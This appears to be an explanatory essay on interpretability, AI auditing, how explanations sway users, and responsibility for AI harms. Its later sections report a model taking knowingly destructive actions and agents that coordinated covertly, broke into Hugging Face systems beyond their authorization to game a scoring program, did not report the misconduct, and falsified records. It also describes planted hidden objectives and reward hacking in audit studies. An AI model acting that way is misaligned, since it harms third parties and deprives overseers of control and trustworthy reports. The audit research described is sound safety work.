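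The COMPAS example is better evidence about trade secrets than about neural networks. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes, Rudin treats COMPAS as a black box because it is proprietary, and its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex. A short rule is also more likely to match a complex model when neither can do very well. Future arrests are hard to predict by any method, and COMPAS is right only about two-thirds of the time.

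Rudin also disputes the common belief that developers must sacrifice accuracy to get a model they can understand. DARPA, a US military research agency, illustrated this trade-off with a chart that placed neural networks at the accurate but unexplainable end. Rudin notes that the chart was not based on data. She expects little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age and income, and developers prepare the data well.

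The pneumonia data discussed earlier support her. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus some terms for pairs of facts. It scored about 0.86 on the same scale as before, slightly above the 0.85 of a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is very hard to read. Doctors could see from each curve how that fact changed the predicted risk.

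The trade-off is harder to avoid with images and language, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so a classifier might identify a bird partly by its wing's resemblance to that of a known species. But Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that such a network can rate two parts as similar for reasons a person would not accept, such as traces of image compression. Models designed to be interpretable therefore also need tests of whether the reasons they display are the ones that produced their outputs.

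OpenAI's sparse networks were one attempt to build a readable language model. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different one, in which part of the model's processing must pass through a layer of named concepts. People can see which concepts were active and change the output by turning one up or down.

In February 2026, Guide Labs, a company led by the Adebayo who tested heat maps in 2018, released Steerling-8B, a larger model of this general kind with eight billion weights. The company says that users can trace each word the model writes to concepts, to parts of the prompt and to its training data, and that it reaches about 90% of the capability of existing models. If independent tests confirm the 90% figure, the loss in performance is smaller than many developers assumed, at least for models of that size. The tests would also need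 to show that the named concepts carry only the information their names suggest. If a concept labelled "income" also carried traces of an applicant's ethnicity, the model would look readable, but the label would hide the information she most needs to know about.

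## Does seeing inside a system improve people's judgement of it?

A faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers have studied this question in two groups, auditors and ordinary users. Auditors are specialists who search a model for flaws, with time, tools and often access to its weights. Ordinary users see one output at a time, perhaps with an explanation, and have to decide whether to act on the output. Internal evidence has sometimes helped auditors, but explanations have often made ordinary users more willing to accept an output, even when it was wrong.

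### A blind search for a hidden goal

The best-known test of auditors is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to pursue a goal of reward hacking, which means getting high training scores in ways its developers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal that goal. Four teams examined the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

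The experiment shows that people can find a concealed flaw without being told what to look for. But four teams are too few to estimate the success rate well. If every team had the same chance of finding the flaw, three successes out of four would fit a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The experiment also used only one model, with a planted flaw, whereas someone auditing a commercial model does not know whether there is anything to find.

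The result also does not show how much it helps to have access to the model's internals. Marks and colleagues introduced one technique, user persona sampling, that does not need such access. The auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal something the model has learned to leave out of its replies. But Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors sometimes need more than conversation with a model, though this finding does not prove that internal tools would have succeeded.

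### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

Human audits are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One copy flattered every user, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in total.

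The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools worked from the outside, using a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation (the target). The auditor's success rate rose to 58.0% with the most successful version, in which the target continued plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. A version with user persona sampling, in which the target wrote the user's messages, reached 53.2%. This version exposed models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the users they invented often said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped expose that behaviour.

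Internal tools did help with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In these models, the auditor found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. But with each of two outside tools, the auditor found it in 15 of 16. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, the auditor's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with the internal tools than with chat alone.

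Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often had useful evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked up features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool changed the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The altered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the auditor wasted time on these confessions. Its success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

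These results apply to one small AI auditor. A human expert might make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable AI auditors may too. They also warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model. Those traces should have helped the internal tools, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the tools' poor performance.

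The value of internal access also depends on the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for medical use and asked an AI auditor to identify them. All three internal tools helped the auditor find biases about race, but one of them, which altered the model's activity, made it worse at finding biases about age. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often the auditor found it without internal tools (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools may therefore be most useful for flaws that a model never mentions, although they can also mislead, as one did for age.

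### Internal evidence in safety assessments

Developers already use internal evidence when they assess new models. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while working towards a user's goal. Anyone could see this from the model's behaviour, but Anthropic also reported, based on its interpretability analyses, that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them.

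This detail could affect the remedy. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if a model deletes files because it has misunderstood what it may delete, but they are less likely to be enough if its internal activity already represents the deletion as forbidden. In a corrected edition of the card, Anthropic (2026) still described the model's alignment risk, roughly the risk of the model itself causing harm against people's intentions, as "very low".

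Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also reports many analyses of the model's internals, including studies of destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and evaluation awareness that the model did not express in words. But Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of behavioural evidence, and the danger was clear without interpreting the model's weights. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

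Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 places its analyses of the model's internals in a chapter on the reliability of the safety assessment. Checking that reliability is probably their most useful role at present, because a model may recognise a test and developers need some way to tell whether it would behave as well outside one. Still, in all three cases Anthropic was judging its own product, and the cards do not show how often such conclusions are right.

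### What auditors need

How far people should trust an audit depends on both how often the auditor finds real flaws and how often it raises false alarms. *AuditBench* measures only the first, because every one of its models has a planted behaviour. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and that an auditor detects 60% of flawed models but also reports a flaw in 20% of sound ones. The auditor will report 6 flawed models and 18 sound ones, so three-quarters of its reports will be wrong. The 76 models it clears will include 4 flawed ones. A clean audit would therefore be useful but no guarantee, since it would reduce the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 5%.

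Auditors therefore need practice on models whose flaws someone else knows, mixed with models that have none. They also need access to both a model's internal activity and its behaviour, so that when an internal tool suggests a flaw, they can check whether it shows up in what the model does. *How to train your model organism* points out that anyone who can read a model's internal activity can almost certainly also talk to it, so the useful comparison is between behavioural methods alone and behavioural methods with internal ones added.

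### A visible model and a strange apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four classic experiments on ordinary users, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predictions. All versions of the model gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers had presented the model.

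People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were better at guessing its predictions. But on typical apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following the model more closely would have made them more accurate.

In two experiments, participants who could see a model's weights corrected an overly high prediction less than those who saw the model as a black box. The prediction was for the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms alone contributed more than $1 million. Participants who could see the weights had the information they needed to notice the problem. The second experiment found the same result with lower prices and 750 new participants.

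Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had earlier. In the last experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared among people who saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The short note helped people notice the three bathrooms better than a full view of the model did.

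This result may differ from the pneumonia study's because the tasks were different. The pneumonia researchers discovered a dangerous rule about asthma by reading a model, but they were examining the model itself, with medical knowledge and no patient waiting for a decision. The people pricing apartments had to make one estimate after another. A readable model may therefore be very useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt it, but of little use to a doctor who sees its weights next to each patient's score.

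### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of single outputs on 1,626 people. In one task, participants decided whether a beer review was mostly positive or negative. They were right 82% of the time on their own, and the AI system was right 84% of the time. When participants saw the system's answer and its confidence, their accuracy rose to 89%. When the system also highlighted the words that had influenced it most, their accuracy was 88%, which is not a significant difference.

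The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right but less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with logic questions from an American law school entrance test. With book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes and learned to rely on the system less. Explanations written by a person worked no better than automatic ones.

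Earlier studies had often found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in those studies the AI system was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such a system more often will improve their score. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept every answer, right or wrong. They gain 8.7 points on the right answers and lose 1.3 on the wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by 7.4 points, though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the system were right only half the time, the same explanation would not improve their accuracy.

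### Explanations written by language models

Bansal's participants saw highlighted words or short arguments, whereas a chatbot can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested such explanations on people who could follow them but could not easily solve the problems themselves. The participants had finished secondary school, and the questions came from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The table gives the results for the five groups of 25 people. The share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from the other two figures.

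| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The full chain of thought made people much more likely to accept right answers and only slightly more likely to accept wrong ones, and it led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did. The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were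 wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation.

The groups were also small, so the gap between 54% and 60%, about 13 judgements out of 200, could easily be due to chance. Guessing would have given 50%, so the safer conclusion is that none of the explanations helped very much. Two-sided arguments are still worth testing on more people, because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often.

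Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues gave people general knowledge questions and found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A reader can use either sources or contradictions to catch a mistake without already knowing the answer.

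### When an explanation helps

An explanation improves a user's judgement only if it makes a wrong output easier to detect than checking the output directly would. Suppose the bank's network gives an applicant a high risk score. If the clerk reads that her income contributed 40 points, that doesn't help him tell whether the score is wrong. If he reads that the score depends on a missed payment in March, he can open her file and see whether she missed it. Checking the score itself could take years, because he would have to lend her the money and wait to see whether she repays it. The explanation can expose a factual error, but it can't show that someone with one missed payment really is a high risk.

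This account fits most of the experiments. Anyone judging a beer review can read the review itself, so highlighted words save little effort. Checking a chain of thought about advanced physics takes much of the skill that the participants lacked. Working out the effect of the weights for the strange apartment was harder than noticing that it had three bathrooms and one bedroom. In each case the explanation gave people a reason to agree but no easy way to find a mistake. People also tend to accept the reasons they are given. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners came to agree with other people's explanations even when these were wrong.

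### What users need

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs). Designers can help people understand the system and its reliability, or encourage them to weigh the evidence themselves. The apartment experiments support the second, since people did better when they made their own estimate first or saw a warning about an unusual case.

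*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when 77 people did three tasks with a language model that supplied plausible false information. Participants who included less of this false information in their answers tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified the model's response. Those who included more repeatedly returned to the response. The study observed these habits but did not assign them, so careful readers may simply have known more about the subject.

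Making people more suspicious of a system is not enough, because they may then reject good advice as well as bad. Palod and colleagues mention a study by Bo and colleagues in which several measures reduced over-reliance on a language model but did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

A confidence figure that matches a system's real error rate can help users decide when to rely on the system. In Bansal's experiments, a confidence figure worked as well as an explanation. A bank could also tell its clerks how often the network has been wrong about similar applicants, flag applications unlike any in the training data, and link each factual claim to the record behind it. None of this requires the clerk to see inside the network, although the bank's experts may have to look inside to learn which cases to flag. The clerk also needs enough time to check and the authority to disagree. If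 a user has only seconds, as a soldier approving a machine-chosen target may, most of the checking has to happen before the system is used.

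## Who is responsible when nobody could foresee what the system did?

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to look for skin cancer in photographs of moles. The network labels one woman's mole harmless, and her doctor sends her home. A year later, the doctor finds that the mole was a melanoma and that the cancer has spread. The woman may want someone to accept blame, explain what happened or pay for her losses. People call all three "responsibility", but the network's opacity affects some more than others.

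### What makes someone blameworthy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility require a causal link between a person and the outcome, which usually means that she had some control over it. They also require that she could know and consider what her action might lead to. Ignorance excuses only someone who could not have known better. If the manual for a diagnostic network includes a warning that the network often misreads moles on dark skin, a doctor who never opened the manual can still be blamed.

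For ordinary machines, these conditions usually make it clear who is responsible. Andreas Matthias gives the example of a candle in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because the man had no reason to expect an explosion. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. Society then bears the cost.

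An opaque network makes it harder to show that anyone met the conditions for blame. The doctor controls whether she follows the network's output, but she cannot see what in the photograph led to it. If the mole looks harmless to her too, she has no reason to overrule a network that is usually right. If the mole looks suspicious to her and she sends the woman home anyway, the network's opacity does not excuse her.

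The programmers did not choose the weights, so they had only indirect control over this output. They could still have counted the training photographs and noticed, for instance, that very few showed this type of melanoma.

The company that sells the network knows most about how often it fails. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical skin-cancer system that is right 94% of the time. Its makers should expect about 600 errors in 10,000 photographs, although they can't predict which patients will be affected. Matthias argues in a footnote that such figures don't help settle who is responsible, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That seems too hasty, because the company can foresee that the network will misdiagnose some patients, and it decides whether to sell it anyway.

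The company or the hospital also decides which errors to risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have melanoma. At one setting, the network detects 19 of the cancers, and 200 healthy people have unnecessary biopsies. At another, it detects 16, and 50 healthy people have unnecessary biopsies. Whoever chose the second setting accepted three more missed cancers in return for fewer biopsies. Patients can ask that person to defend the choice, and nobody needs to interpret the network's weights to do so. Cooper and colleagues warn that people can treat an error rate as a fixed property of a system, even though it results from human decisions.

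### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argues that learning machines undermine the traditional division of responsibility between manufacturer and operator. He imagines an office tower lift that keeps adjusting to traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation, and nobody in the building chose those settings. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, since nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. He thinks society will have to deal with the gap, because giving up learning machines is unrealistic. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

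The argument for a responsibility gap relies partly on opacity and partly on some machines continuing to learn while people use them. Such machines learn by trial and error, so they have to make mistakes. Continued learning is the better reason to expect a gap, but it applies to fewer systems. A hospital, for example, can use a network whose weights stay fixed after training. If the company lets the network go on learning from new patients, it has chosen to do so and could have known that its tests would go out of date.

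Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but some of his critics consider it the main one.

### Four older barriers to accountability

In 1996, before neural networks were common, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from being held accountable for harm involving computers. She revisited them in 2022 with Cooper and other co-authors. All four could apply in the case of the woman with melanoma.

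One barrier to assigning responsibility is the problem of "many hands". Different groups may have collected the photographs, trained the network and bought it for the hospital. The company may have started from a general-purpose model trained by a larger firm. A mistake could have entered at any of these stages, or in the camera. Cooper and colleagues consider it technically possible, though difficult, to trace such harm.

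Developers may also call the misdiagnosis a bug, as if software errors were a natural hazard. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning than it was for software in 1996, because even a very good network makes errors. But people can test the excuse by counting the errors. At 94% accuracy, the network should misread about 60 of the hospital's next 1,000 photographs, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 45 and 75. If it misreads 90, something else has probably gone wrong, such as a change of camera or a different mix of patients, and the company should have been watching for that.

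Blaming the computer is another way to avoid finding a responsible person. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing. People can blame chance in the same way. Cooper and colleagues cite a study by Forde and others which found that a tumour-detection network's performance could vary surprisingly with the order of its training examples. A company might call a missed tumour bad luck, even though its staff could have trained several versions and compared them.

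The remaining barrier is ownership without liability: software companies claim strong property rights but try to avoid paying for harm. A company's contract with the hospital may disclaim the company's responsibility for errors, and the company may cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

Only some of these barriers depend on opacity. If researchers could interpret every weight, developers would find it harder to blame bugs or chance. But just as many people would have worked on the network, and the contract would still disclaim liability. Rystrøm and colleagues note that even hand-written rules can spread accountability among many people. In government, it may be unclear whether the official who relied on a system, the agency that deployed it, or the vendor should answer for it.

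### Why the nearest operator gets the blame

When it is hard to identify who was at fault, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this person after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. That person takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology and often the people who designed and managed it.

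One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, so the operators judged it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

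Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information from a badly designed control room, so the plant was in effect a black box to them. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, which workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

Elish applies the same idea to self-driving cars. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges. Elish picked a few well-known accidents, so her study shows how misplaced blame can arise but not how common it is.

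The doctor could easily end up in the same position. If the hospital requires her to make every final decision but allows her thirty seconds per photograph, she gets the blame without much control. The same risk applies to Wood's proposal that people act as "handlers" of opaque systems, which is partly meant to clarify who is responsible. Handlers can fairly accept that responsibility only if they have the time, training and authority to keep a system out of situations where it performs badly.

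### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four problems. The table applies their distinctions to the missed melanoma.

| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | No individual could have predicted or prevented the error |
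| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | The doctor can't tell her patient why the network called the mole harmless |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain its actions to a forum that can question and judge it | A public hospital left the network's settings to a private company, which won't discuss them |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared goals | The engineers assume that patient safety is the hospital's job |

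Each of these can fail while the others hold. If the hospital's managers ignored a warning about the network, they are clearly culpable, but the doctor still can't explain its output to her patient. Experts might instead discover that a shadow on the photograph misled the network, so the doctor could explain the error even though nobody could have predicted it. A hospital could also answer every question from a parliamentary committee about why it bought the network, while the engineers who maintain it take no interest in safety. Their active responsibility has then failed, even if no patient has been harmed.

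Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap existed before learning machines. Large companies and bureaucracies have long caused harm for which no single member deserved the blame. AI adds to the problem because its behaviour is harder to predict and explain, which gives more people a legitimate excuse.

### Is there really a gap?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. By similar reasoning, the hospital had some control over the misdiagnosis, because it could have decided not to use the network. But the hospital may still say it could not have foreseen the misdiagnosis.

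Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is a process flexible enough to adapt to new technology. This is plausible for explanation and correction, because the woman can demand answers and the hospital can withdraw the network. It is less convincing for culpability, because a person who ought to answer questions may have done nothing wrong.

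Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is culpable, but they don't think this is a moral problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller want a new technology to reduce the total risk and to keep the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that AI, unlike bridge building, has no settled standard of reasonable care yet. If engineers alone decide what is feasible, they may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. Courts have faced this problem in medicine and have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide whether a doctor was negligent.

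A more direct answer to Matthias is that people are culpable for using a system they know to be unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. The manager is culpable even without foreseeing a particular crash, because they knew this and went ahead anyway.

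This answer works well when managers are reckless, as they would be if they bought the network because of a brochure and never tried it on the hospital's own patients. But suppose they tested it on thousands of patients, chose a cautious setting and had a doctor examine every doubtful case. They found that this arrangement missed 5 melanomas in every 100, while doctors working alone missed 10. The managers still knew that it would miss some. If that knowledge made them culpable for the woman's misdiagnosis, they would have been culpable for even more missed cancers had they let doctors work alone. The better conclusion is that nobody deserves blame for her misdiagnosis.

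Even when everyone takes all reasonable care, some harms will therefore be nobody's fault. This gap in culpability is smaller than Matthias suggested, and his Mars example shows that people already accept some blameless accidents. Opacity makes it harder to tell which harms are nobody's fault, because if nobody knows what a network responds to, nobody can be sure which tests would have been enough.

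The standard of care can also change. Cooper and colleagues observe that new debugging tools can turn an error that once seemed inevitable into evidence of negligence. Suppose an inexpensive interpretability tool could show that the network relied on the rulers doctors sometimes place beside suspicious moles. A company that did not use the tool could no longer claim it had no way of knowing about the problem.

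### Which duties depend on knowing the internal processing?

People often confuse responsibility with liability, especially the legal duty to pay compensation, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. Compensation requires the least knowledge of a system's internal processing. Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues support this for harm that many people contributed to, because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. The woman might still have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped her, but she wouldn't have to show why the network made its mistake.

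Paying compensation does not replace the other duties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may be able to afford any compensation, and that a liability rule does not penalise dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused provable harm.

Blame depends mainly on what people did, what they knew and what they could have found out. Test reports and ignored warnings may be better evidence of this than the system's weights. Understanding the system's internal processing can still help, for example by showing that a test available at the time would have exposed the weakness. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. Experts might take months to work out why a network failed, and their explanation would not show that anyone could have predicted the failure.

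The duty to explain depends more than the other duties on understanding the system's internal processing, though only in part. The doctor can tell the woman why she relied on the network, how it had performed in tests and what she checked herself without interpreting the weights. But she can't explain why it classified this mole as harmless unless someone investigates how it processed the photograph, or at least how its output changes when parts of the photograph change.

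Someone who asks for an explanation may also want the decision changed. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it was built to receive. If a loan applicant missed a payment because she was in hospital, and the bank's network has no input for that, it can't take her reason into account. She needs a person who can listen to her and has the authority to overrule the network, even if that person doesn't understand its weights.

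## What can investigators and courts establish after harm?

After an accident, investigators try to find out what happened and why, and a court may have to decide who pays for it. Both can learn a great deal without interpreting a network's weights if someone kept good records of what the system received, produced and did.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber test car mentioned earlier hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber for a playback of the data its driving system had recorded. The table summarizes the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

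| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and moving along the next lane |
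| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Every time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Its designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

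The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. After the one-second delay, the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

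The recorded speeds show that the car could have stopped if the system had predicted her path by 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was still about 48 metres away. At 44.6 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second, it needed about 28 metres to stop at the hardest braking its software allowed, or about 42 metres if the braking built up as gradually as the software required. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was about 22 metres away, which was too close to stop.

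Investigators established all of this without interpreting the system's weights. The timeline does not show what in the sensor data made the system classify the pedestrian as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another, which an engineer would need to know to improve the classification. But even with the same unreliable classifications, the car would have been safer if it had kept the record of her movements, and Uber made that change after the crash.

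A camera inside the car also showed that the operator had looked down 23 times in roughly the three minutes before the impact, and that she was looking down from 6 seconds until about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019).

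Investigators find it harder to establish what would have happened with a different system. Uber had switched off the car's original Volvo emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with different walking speeds and angles. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the others. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Both results are plausible, but each came from a company with an interest in it.

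The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars its reports from civil claims for damages. A victim's family therefore has to prove the same points in court with other evidence.

### Inferring a motive at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the explanation common at the time, that the agents wanted to steal the test answers.

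Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied the agents' chains of thought and reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

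Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had found another way to produce the required answers, but their chains of thought show that they expected the scoring program to check their records and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's program did not check for this. Someone with only Hugging Face's logs would have seen intruders taking private data, with little to suggest that the intruders already had their answers.

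To measure how common this motive was, the researchers had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, but the agents' earlier behaviour supports the finding, because most of the activity on the board before the attack concerned ways to fool the scoring program.

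The chains of thought are also evidence of whether the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Only three to six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did. If a person had written the remark about authorization, it would be strong evidence of what they knew. It is weaker evidence about a language model, because a model's chain of thought may leave out or misstate what influenced its actions.

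The researchers had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no fee, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model involved. The researchers say their report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

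At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries because the agents had been experimenting with ways to disguise their actions. The false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed more convincing ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The researchers think they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

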